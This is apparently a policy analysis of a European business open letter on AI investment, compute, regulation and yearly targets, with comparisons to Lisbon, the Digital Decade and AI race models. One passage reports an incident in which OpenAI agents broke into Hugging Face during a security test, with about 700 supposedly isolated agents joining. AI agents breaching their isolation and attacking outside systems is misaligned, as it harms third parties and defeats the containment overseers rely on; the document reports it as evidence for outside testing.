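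The cut-off is the best evidence for their position, because it was partly a safety decision and Europeans had no say in it. Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* reports that Macron thought it a "good thing" that American officials had recognised the danger of such models, but called the measure "strictly nationalist". A few days later, at the G7 summit in France, European leaders asked Washington to share access to the latest models, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). They could appeal to mutual interest but had no comparable model to offer in exchange.

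The argument also has a technical version. Nicole Lemke of the think tank Interface told Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*, that expertise at the frontier builds on itself, including the ability to evaluate AI systems. Someone who has trained a large model knows where another model's developers might have hidden or missed a weakness. Lemke concludes that Europe needs enough depth in models and hardware, not that it must win the race to build the largest models.

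Britain's example suggests that a country can get some of this influence for less money. Its AI Security Institute has tested American models before their release since 2024, although no British-owned company competes with OpenAI. The institute's budget was about £66 million a year in 2025, a small fraction of what a frontier developer spends. But it relies on the companies' cooperation, and it can recruit from Google DeepMind, which is based in London. An institute in Brussels would at first lack both that cooperation and that source of recruits.

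The history of nuclear arms control gives some support to both sides. Ireland, which has never had nuclear weapons, led the campaign at the United Nations for a treaty to stop their spread. The United States and the Soviet Union then drafted most of the text, which allowed them to keep their own weapons. A country without the technology can put an issue on the agenda, but it may not get the terms it wants.

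### Would another competitor make the race more dangerous?

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this problem, in which several teams race to build a very powerful AI. The teams differ in skill, and each chooses how much care to take, but care slows it down. The team with the highest skill minus care finishes first, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful that team was.

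Suppose the leader has a skill of 10 and the next team a skill of 4, and both would rather risk a disaster than lose. The leader can give up almost 6 points to be careful and still win. If a newcomer with a skill of 8 enters, the leader can give up less than 2. A newcomer with a skill of 3 would not affect how careful the leader can be.

On this model, Europe would add little pressure while its AI is far behind, as it is now, and much more if the signatories got what they want. A team that is behind is also the most tempted to skip precautions to catch up. The danger is smaller when the teams don't dread each other's victory, because losing is then better than a disaster and nobody has to take desperate risks. A European laboratory might therefore worry American companies less than a Chinese one does.

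AI companies have responded to new rivals. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a surprisingly good model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the new competition invigorating and wrote that "we will pull up some releases". Three months later, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A European competitor could trigger that clause only if it released such a system without those safeguards.

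The Centre for Future Generations wants its proposed "CERN for AI" to develop trustworthy general-purpose models. It would have an advantage over a start-up because it wouldn't need to beat anyone to market. But competition may still lead it to abandon that purpose. Anthropic's founders also wanted a safety-minded company at the frontier, and Anthropic is now one of the companies setting the pace of AI development.

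The alternative is to use Europe's market and laws to limit what everyone may build or sell. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacks clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. He also sees no credible plan for what Europe would do if developers couldn't show that a system stays under meaningful human control. In September 2025, scientists and former politicians launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal for governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Less than a month remains, and neither the September statement nor the Paris Call contains such limits. The closest either comes is the idea of convening states when capabilities cross a threshold.

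Europe has real power over AI companies because few want to give up a market of 450 million people. It has less power over a model that stays inside an American laboratory, since the AI Act mainly applies to models that developers put on the European market. A dangerous system could cause harm before anyone offers it for sale. The Paris Call covers internal use but is voluntary, so for now Europe mostly has to trust companies until they bring a model to market. Companies can also keep their models out of the EU, as Meta did with one in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation.

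Limits on the leading AI companies might help Europe catch up. If American companies agreed to slow down, the gap in models would grow more slowly, so the signatories would have a selfish reason to support a slowdown. A fixed cap on everyone's computing power would help them less if it came while Europe was still behind, because the leading companies would keep the models they already had.

### Using AI instead of building the largest models

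Von der Leyen took a third position in her State of the Union speech on 16 September, saying that Europe doesn't have to develop the frontier technology to get the greatest value from it. Soares and Jahangir call this a major shift from 2025, when she described European AI as essential to the continent's future independence. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) promises initiatives for AI in health, transport, farming and food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space, all fields where Europe has data.

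In the same speech she said she wanted Europe to help "pace the frontier", which means controlling how fast developers build more capable models, and planned to bring the main laboratories together to discuss it. The two ideas are compatible, because a government that isn't funding its own frontier models can call for everyone to slow down with little risk of seeming hypocritical. The signatories wrote their letter about a month later, and their complaint that Europe can't be satisfied with regulating what others invent reads like a reply to her.

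The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* further supports this approach by arguing that Europe can't afford to build its own version of every technology. Europe needs leverage and choice, which don't require ownership. A hospital that can switch between three suppliers is safer from political pressure than one that has to use a single European product.

The argument works as long as there is another good model to switch to. A directive like the one in June could cover every American model at once, leaving only Chinese models or weaker European ones. Open models reduce the danger, because no government can withdraw a model that a hospital has already downloaded. But the hospital would get no updates and would fall behind hospitals in countries with full access.

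Using AI in industry also raises different safety problems from building it. A model that reads X-rays is unlikely to escape human control, but it can miss tumours in patients unlike those in its training data. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would address this, but the EU has just postponed them. If Europe follows von der Leyen's approach, those duties matter more to its citizens than rules for the largest models.

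### Does the urgency come from company marketing?

In a budget speech in May 2025, von der Leyen said that AI was expected to approach human reasoning the following year. That November, 73 scientists asked her to retract the statement. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* reports that their main complaint was that the forecast relied on promotional statements by technology executives. RTÉ reports that they also accused her of promoting "AI hype" and wanted the Commission to use impartial scientific evidence to assess companies' marketing claims.

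The forecast has held up much better than the scientists' criticism implied. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, September 2026). Computers have checked the proof, so nobody has to rely on OpenAI's claim that it is correct. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in physics.

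AI is less reliable at ordinary work. On the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, the best agent's work is at least as good as a professional's on 41.3% of projects, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). But the best agent managed only 2.5% a year earlier, when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025).

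The scientists were still right about how the Commission should form its views, because a chief executive who is raising money has a reason to exaggerate, and von der Leyen could have turned out wrong on the same evidence. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute made a similar complaint in September 2026, when she recognised the phrase "pace the frontier" in von der Leyen's speech as the language of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Critics have now objected to the Commission borrowing both companies' grand promises and their warnings of danger.

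A July 2026 incident is better evidence of the danger than executives' statements. OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. A company would be unlikely to choose such an incident to market itself. The incident supports the September signers' case for outside testing more directly than The54's case for investment, since a richer Europe using the same methods could have had the same accident.

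### Which of the demands could serve safety?

**Public compute.** Safety researchers need chips too. They remove the safeguards from open models to learn the worst that criminals could do with them, and they run agents thousands of times to catch rare failures. If governments set aside a tenth of the scientists' maximum share of a gigafactory for this work, researchers would have about 1,700 chips. Most academics in the 2024 survey could use eight or fewer.

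The same chips can just as easily train a more capable model, so the effect on safety depends on who gets to use them. Evaluators also can't test a closed model, however many chips they have, without the developer's permission or a law that requires access, and a law would be the cheaper way to get it. Governments can at least plan for catching up and safety together. Six days before the letter's release, Britain and Norway agreed to cooperate on compute, AI security and international governance in a single text, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

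The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen already does safety research without being told to. Maksym Andriushchenko leads a group there on AI safety and alignment (making models do what people intend), and Jonas Geiping also works on safety. More independent institutes like it would probably hire more safety researchers. They could also train evaluators for governments, which now compete with AI companies for a small number of experts.

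But an institute that works as closely with companies as the signatories want may hesitate to publish a company's bad test result. Governments could protect evaluators by giving them their own budget and an explicit right to publish. A European evaluation body with the same budget as Britain's would cost about €530 million over seven years, or a third of a percent of the research programme in the Irish draft.

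The institutes would also have to decide what to publish. Open research lets others find mistakes, and Europe's academics and several of its companies prefer to release their models openly. However, anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. The Paris Call acknowledged this risk and aimed to address it without losing the benefits of openness, but didn't explain how. The rule would need to be stricter for a model that could help somebody design a virus than for one that reads legal contracts, where the risk is negligible.

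Governments that become anchor customers can set conditions on what they buy. A ministry could require every supplier of a powerful model to submit to independent testing and report serious failures. Because these terms would apply equally to American and European bidders, they would be easier to reconcile with trade rules than a preference for local firms. They would also reward companies that had already paid for good testing, including any European ones.

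The demand for simpler rules is the one most likely to work against safety, because the signatories don't exempt any part of EU digital law, not even the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, experts and organisations objected that the Commission's first AI Omnibus proposal had already gone far beyond the "technical changes" it was supposed to make. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, finds it ironic that von der Leyen praises guardrails while the Commission joins the technology industry in deregulating.

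The signatories could remove most of this conflict by adding one sentence that exempts the duties for the most capable models from any cuts. This wouldn't burden the typical start-up on their list, since a company that makes translations or synthetic speech doesn't train models anywhere near the Act's threshold. The few European developers that might reach it would have to meet the same standard as OpenAI, which is about the least the September signers could ask for.

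## How have leaders responded, and would yearly targets hold them to it?

Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, is the one head of government who has clearly answered the letter. On 19 November, the day after its release, he announced a high-level AI summit in Warsaw for early 2027 and said he would ask other EU leaders to join in. The budget summit a week later ended without a decision on AI. The signatories also wrote to António Costa and Ursula von der Leyen, neither of whom seems to have replied publicly by early December.

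Judging by the response to earlier appeals, the signatories are more likely to get lighter rules than new money. The yearly targets they want probably wouldn't change that unless governments faced consequences for missing them.

### Tusk's two plans

Rzeczpospolita's *Tusk chce zorganizować europejski szczyt AI w Polsce. Wskazał kluczowe cele* (2026) reports that Tusk wants the summit to work out a framework for an "EMBL for AI" and an "Airbus for AI". He said the aim was to coordinate European action, not to adopt another set of declarations.

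European governments founded the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), a research organisation, by treaty in 1974 and still fund it jointly. Tusk's version of it would bring scientists, compute and capital together in one world-class centre to develop European AI models. This is close to the letter's demand for flagship institutes, but more ambitious than the ELLIS Institutes, which don't have the chips to train large models. EMBL requires most of its scientists to leave within nine years. This spreads their knowledge around Europe, but a model developer with the same rule would lose its most experienced people.

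The "Airbus for AI" would be a European consortium for AI in factories and in machines such as robots. The letter doesn't ask for one. Airbus began in 1970 as a French-German partnership and first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003, after decades of repayable government loans. It is a good example of European governments sticking with an industrial project. But AI developers replace their models several times a year, so a consortium that took even five years to agree on who builds what would be too late.

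Tusk attached no sum to either plan. Leaders will try to settle the 2028–2034 budget, the decision the signatories care about most, on 17–18 December. The Warsaw summit will come too late to affect it unless those talks fail, in which case Tusk could raise AI funding again.

The letter wasn't the only reason for the summit, and it probably gave Tusk a good occasion for something he already wanted to do. On 13 November, five days before the letter's release, Money.pl's *Tak Tusk chce zrewolucjonizować AI. "Zacznijmy działać"* (2026) reported Tusk's statement that EU countries could become 27 times more productive in AI by joining forces. He wanted all 27 member states to pool their AI investment, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Tusk issues statement proposing unification of Europe on AI race* (2026). Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) reported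 that EU leaders were discussing AI that same day. Tusk may also have known that the letter was coming, since its text is dated 15 October and one signatory, Rafał Brzoska, had drawn up deregulation proposals for him in 2025.

His figure of 27 is a slogan, because pooling money doesn't multiply it. If 27 countries each put €1 billion into a common fund, Europe still has €27 billion. Pooling is valuable because it lets them buy one large cluster instead of 27 small ones and avoids duplicated work.

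Money.pl's *Tusk zaprasza czołowych inżynierów. "Rewolucja nie będzie czekać"* (2026) says that Tusk is inviting leading AI scientists and entrepreneurs to Warsaw. Winning over other governments may be harder. In his announcement, he named Emmanuel Macron and Sweden's Ulf Kristersson as partners who had heard him argue for less defensive regulation and more effort to build markets and infrastructure. However, Sweden wants a smaller EU budget, and France defends farm subsidies. Poland has for years been the largest net recipient of EU money, much of it for regional development. If AI funding has to come out of regional funding, Tusk will have to choose between the two.

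### Who gave Europe 18 months?

Jim Hagemann Snabe, a Dane who has been the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI since June, warned that Europe had at most 18 months to catch up in AI. He also chairs the supervisory board of the German engineering company Siemens and used to be co-chief executive of SAP. The Polish computer magazine PC Format reported his warning on 1 December in *Europa ma maksymalnie 18 miesięcy na nadrobienie zaległości w AI* (2026), based on a Reuters story.

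Snabe gave the warning at a press conference in Brussels on 30 November, where he presented a "blueprint" to von der Leyen. As quoted in B.T.'s Danish report *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), he gives Europe about 12 to 18 months to create momentum and direction, so that it can be among the leaders in the responsible development and use of industrial AI. This is narrower than the headlines, because the deadline is for getting started and applies only to industrial AI. He calls Europe "far behind" in developing AI but thinks it can still gain a lot from using it.

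Snabe had planned an ordinary report for March 2027 but brought his recommendations forward because AI was moving so fast. He wants Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, up from under 5% now. He also recommends creating a European chip design house, developing European models for research and cybersecurity, and introducing AI in six sectors, including health and transport. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) adds simpler rules, faster certification and more investment to the list.

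Much of this matches the letter, but it isn't a reply, because Snabe had been working on it since June. He also has an interest in it, since Siemens sells industrial software and would gain from a European push into AI for factories.

Others made similar proposals that autumn. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which Philippe Aghion and Margrethe Vestager backed in September, also includes the 15% target. IO+ notes that the former Italian minister Vittorio Colao called for a 28th regime and more computing capacity in October. The September strategy is the most independent of these proposals. It took no money or editorial direction from companies, governments or EU institutions, and its few industry experts could comment on drafts but not vote on the text. The54, by contrast, invited company founders to sign a letter about what companies like theirs need.

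So many people are asking for the same things that if leaders do act, nobody will be able to tell who persuaded them. The deadlines can't be tested either, because nobody who set one describes what an observer would see right after it passed that would show it was too late. The September strategy's backers gave Europe a year, Snabe gives it until somewhere between November 2027 and May 2028, and the signatories point to the budget.

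### Three earlier appeals

European leaders have received many such letters. The table compares three recent ones.

| Appeal | Main request | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024, organised by Meta | Quick, consistent decisions that let developers train AI on European data | Privacy authorities accepted such training case by case in December 2024 |
| July 2025, "stop the clock", 49 business leaders | A two-year pause in the AI Act | A delay of 12 to 16 months for high-risk systems and none for general-purpose models |
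| February 2026, 75 chief executives | More investment in technology and a completed capital market | No agreed budget and no completed capital market by December 2026 |

The 2024 letter *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI* warned that Europe would miss out on open models and on models that handle text, images and speech together. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed it. Total Telecom's *Leading tech firms urge EU for regulatory cohesion on AI* lists Spotify and Ericsson among the companies involved.

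The signers got much of what they wanted within three months, but the timing suggests the letter may not have been the cause. About two weeks before it came out, Ireland's data-protection authority, which supervises Meta in Europe, had asked its EU counterparts for a common opinion. EU law gave them a deadline to answer, so an opinion was due that winter regardless of the letter.

In May 2026, the heads of ASML, Airbus, SAP, Siemens, Nokia, Mistral and Ericsson also published a joint article. A month later, Snabe, who has ties to both Siemens and SAP, became the Commission's envoy. Large companies clearly had access to the Commission by means other than open letters, though the timing doesn't show that the article influenced his appointment.

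### How companies got a delay to the AI Act

The "stop the clock" letter looks like the best evidence that an open letter can change EU law. On 3 July 2025, business leaders from companies including Airbus, ASML and Mistral asked the Commission to postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which were due to apply a month later, and the high-risk rules.

A Commission spokesman rejected the request the next day. He said there would be no stopping the clock, no grace period and no pause. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule that August. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, and the Digital Omnibus later made that delay law.

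The idea of delaying the Act predated the business leaders' letter. The European standards bodies had already missed their April 2025 deadline for standards to support the high-risk rules, which gave supporters of a delay a strong practical argument. At a meeting of ministers in early June, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that postponing parts of the Act shouldn't be ruled out if the standards weren't ready. Kristersson called for a pause later that month.

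Mario Draghi added to the pressure in September by calling for a pause in the high-risk rules. During trade disputes, the American government pushed the EU to loosen its digital laws. At a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025, the day before the Commission's proposal, Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, backed a one-year delay. Civil-society groups had written to the Commission in July to oppose any delay, without success.

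The business leaders asked for a pause in both sets of rules, but only the high-risk rules were delayed. Those were also the only rules that lacked standards, which suggests that the missing standards mattered more than the leaders' letter. Developers of general-purpose models had a code of practice to follow from July 2025, and their duties went ahead. If the letter had been decisive, those developers would probably have received some relief too. The comparison isn't perfect, because Parliament and governments could hardly have changed the law in the month before those duties began. But they could have suspended the duties later in the Omnibus, and they didn't.

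The letter probably made it easier for politicians to support a delay that the Commission might well have needed anyway. The 54 can hope to do the same for simpler rules, since the Commission is already reviewing digital law and several large governments want cuts.

Money is harder to get this way because a dedicated AI allocation would leave less for others, whereas delaying the AI Act did not require anyone to find €10 billion.

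### Have leaders ignored every warning?

Three former prime ministers, Tony Blair, Sanna Marin of Finland and Matteo Renzi of Italy, launched their own call to action in November 2025. Covering the Tony Blair Institute's launch, the business publication The Innovator wrote that leaders had largely ignored similar warnings in 1994, 2003 and 2024. The 2024 warning was Draghi's report on competitiveness, and the Tony Blair Institute says the EU had implemented only 11% of that report's nearly 400 recommendations.

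That is the share implemented in full. In a count published in September 2025, the European Policy Innovation Council, a Brussels think tank, also found 11% fully implemented, with another 20% partly implemented, 46% in progress, and less than a quarter showing no progress. The report was then a year old, and an EU law commonly takes two years from proposal to adoption.

It is therefore too strong to say that Draghi was ignored. The proposed European Competitiveness Fund, the 28th regime and the review of digital law all draw partly on his ideas. The Commission took up those ideas quickly, but they slowed down or shrank when they reached governments. So the signatories were right to address governments, although governments have also found it hardest to agree.

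### The fifth demand

The signatories' proposal to publish targets and review them every year is sensible, because a government can be held to a number but not to a vague promise to "lead in AI." But someone has to choose the numbers, and in each of the letter's four areas a government could meet its target without making real progress.

| Area | A usable measure | How to meet it without much progress |
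|---|---|---|
| Investment | Public money paid out each year | Relabel existing digital projects as AI |
| Compute | Computing power installed in Europe | Count American companies' data centres |
| Talent | AI researchers arriving minus those leaving | Count data analysts as AI researchers |
| Adoption | Share of firms using AI in their main work | Count every firm that pays for a chatbot |

Compute is the easiest to work through because Snabe has proposed a number. Suppose leaders adopt his 15% for the end of 2030 and start from 5% at the end of 2026. Europe's share has to triple in four years, which means multiplying it by about 1.32 each year:

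| End of year | Europe's share of world AI compute |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% |
| 2027 | 6.6% |
| 2028 | 8.7% |
| 2029 | 11.4% |
| 2030 | 15% |

If the Europe 2031 forecast is right, the share will be 8% in 2028 and fall afterwards. Leaders reviewing the 2028 figures would see only a small shortfall and could conclude that they were doing well, even though they were already on course to miss the target badly. The 2030 share depends on sites that need land, power and permits well before then, so a yearly review of the share would reveal the problem about two years too late.

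Leaders would do better to review the earlier steps, such as how many gigawatts of new sites have a permit, a grid connection and an order for chips. Governments also have much more control over these steps than over Europe's share of the world total, which can fall even when Europe adds a lot of capacity, if American companies expand faster.

### The Lisbon Strategy

EU leaders have tried yearly reviews before. In Lisbon in March 2000, the heads of government of the then 15 members set out to make the EU the world's most competitive and dynamic knowledge-based economy by 2010. They agreed to raise employment to 70% of working-age people, and two years later they added a target of 3% of GDP for research and development. They planned to meet every spring to check progress, using a Commission report and a set of indicators. The signatories now want almost exactly this procedure for AI.

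The EU missed both targets. Employment rose from about 62% in 2000 to 66% in 2008, then fell to 64% by 2010. The financial crisis explains the fall, but employment was already four points below the target before the crisis began. Research spending rose only from about 1.8% of GDP to 2%. It was still around 2.2% in 2024, more than two decades after leaders first promised 3%.

Wim Kok, who had agreed the goals as Dutch prime minister, led a review of them in 2004. His group mainly blamed a lack of determined political action, but also an overloaded agenda, poor coordination and conflicting priorities. There were more than a hundred indicators, so nearly every country could find one on which it did well. The group wanted 14 indicators and a public ranking, which it would use to praise the best governments and shame the worst.

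Leaders relaunched the strategy in 2005 with fewer priorities but no official ranking of that kind. Instead, each government wrote a national reform programme and the Commission commented on it. Heads of government are poor judges of each other, because a leader who criticises a colleague in the spring may need that colleague's vote in the summer and may miss their own target the next year.

The distant deadline also weakened the promise. Of the 15 heads of government who set the targets for 2010, only Jean-Claude Juncker of Luxembourg was still in office that year. Blair, whose institute now criticises a lack of political will, was among the 14 who had left. Macron will leave office in 2027, so he would not have to answer as president for a target set for 2030.

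The strategy had some effect in countries that made its targets national policy. Germany did this with the 3% research target, raised its research spending from about 2.4% of GDP in 2000 to 2.7% in 2010, and passed 3% later in the 2010s. Sweden and Finland were already above or close to 3% when leaders set the target, so their success is little evidence that the target worked.

### The Digital Decade

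The EU's current digital targets have a firmer legal basis. In December 2022, Parliament and national governments adopted the Digital Decade programme as a binding decision, with targets for 2030. Every country must publish a roadmap, and the Commission reports on progress each year. The Commission can recommend measures to a country that falls behind, but can't fine that country.

| Target for 2030 | Starting point | Latest figure or forecast |
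|---|---|---|
| 20 million computing specialists | 9 million in 2021 | 10.3 million in 2024 |
| 80% of adults with basic digital skills | 54% in 2021 | 56% in 2023 |
| 20% of world production of advanced chips | 9.8% in 2022 | 11.7% forecast for 2030 |

The number of specialists grew by a little over 0.4 million a year between 2021 and 2024. To reach 20 million, it would have to grow by 1.6 million a year from then on. Universities can't train people that fast, and employers elsewhere want the same people.

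The chip target also depended on money and decisions outside the Commission's control. The European Court of Auditors found in 2025 that the Commission was responsible for only about 5% of the money its chip plans relied on. Governments and companies controlled the rest, and when Intel dropped a huge factory in Magdeburg, officials could not make up for the loss. A 15% compute target would have the same weakness, since private companies would have to build most of the data centres.

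By contrast, the EU met its target of having a first computer with quantum acceleration by 2025. It could do so by buying one, which it installed in Poznań that June.

The Digital Decade also has an AI target, which shows why a new one would need careful wording. The target is for 75% of firms to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. A firm that uses only one of these counts, so Europe could reach 75% without any more firms using AI. More than half of firms already qualified in 2023, when only 8% used AI.

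Forecasts in this field have been poor as well. In 2024 the Commission projected that only 17% of firms would use AI by 2030 if the trend continued. Eurostat measured 20% in 2025. Adoption rose because chatbots had become good and cheap, not because of national roadmaps. If leaders had set a target of 20% for 2030, they could now claim to have met it five years early.

### What would make a target enforceable?

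A target needs a precise definition, someone responsible for it and someone else to measure it. Lisbon and the Digital Decade had some of these, but neither attached serious consequences to missing a target. The EU's experience elsewhere suggests such consequences matter most.

The renewable energy law of 2009 gave every EU country a legally binding target for the share of its energy that would come from renewables in 2020. The Netherlands was clearly going to miss its target, so it agreed to pay Denmark about €100 million to count some of Denmark's surplus as its own. The EU reached 22%, above its target of 20%, and of today's 27 members only France fell short. Cheaper wind and solar power helped, but the Dutch payment suggests that governments also felt bound by their targets.

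A penalty also has to be enforced, though. EU law has long allowed fines for euro countries that run excessive deficits, but no country has ever paid one. France and Germany persuaded other finance ministers to suspend the procedure against them in 2003, and in 2016 the EU set the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero. Ministers find it very hard to punish one another's countries, especially large ones.

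Tying money to milestones has worked better. The EU's pandemic recovery fund paid governments only after they met agreed milestones, and the Commission held back part of the payment when they didn't. Governments passed reforms they had put off for years. But they also negotiated the milestones themselves, and the Court of Auditors criticised many of the milestones for measuring activity more than results. A country could be paid for buying computers without showing that anyone used them.

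The Commission has proposed a similar system for much of the national and regional money in the 2028–2034 budget. Leaders could use it for AI without creating a new institution, by making part of a country's payment depend on connecting a data centre to the grid within a fixed time, or on taxing employee stock options only when the shares are sold. Poorer countries would rightly object that this punishes them most, because they depend more on EU money, while Germany or the Netherlands would hardly notice the loss.

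Fear can also push governments to meet a target when there is no penalty for missing it. In 2014, when NATO members promised to move towards spending 2% of GDP on defence within ten years, only three of them met that level. By 2025 all were expected to. No court could have forced them, but Russia invaded Ukraine and American presidents threatened to withdraw protection. NATO also had one simple measure, which it published for every country every year, so everyone knew whom to blame. The closest AI has come to such a shock was in June, when Washington suspended access to two Anthropic models, and that wasn't enough to get AI money into a budget deal in November.

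### An index from outside

The signatories can measure progress without waiting for leaders. Kostanic reports that they plan an AI index meant to force real accountability, and The54's website already has a page called "Progress". An outside group can publish the ranking by country that governments refused to publish after Kok's review. Such a figure can attract attention, as the Draghi count did when politicians and journalists quoted its 11% for months. But a single number can also easily mislead, since the Draghi count gave a minor change of procedure the same weight as a new fund.

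An index that reports four or five measures separately would be harder to dismiss than one combined score, in which a good result for adoption could hide a bad one for compute. Eurostat and Epoch AI already collect most of the data on adoption and chips. Measuring talent would take new work, because nobody yet counts in a consistent way how many AI researchers each country gains and loses.

The group would also need to let someone else compile the index. If governments were scored on how much they spent, they could score well by giving the signatories what they asked for. The index would be much more convincing if it also measured what the money achieved, and if the group published the figures even in years when a European supplier or flagship institute had done badly.
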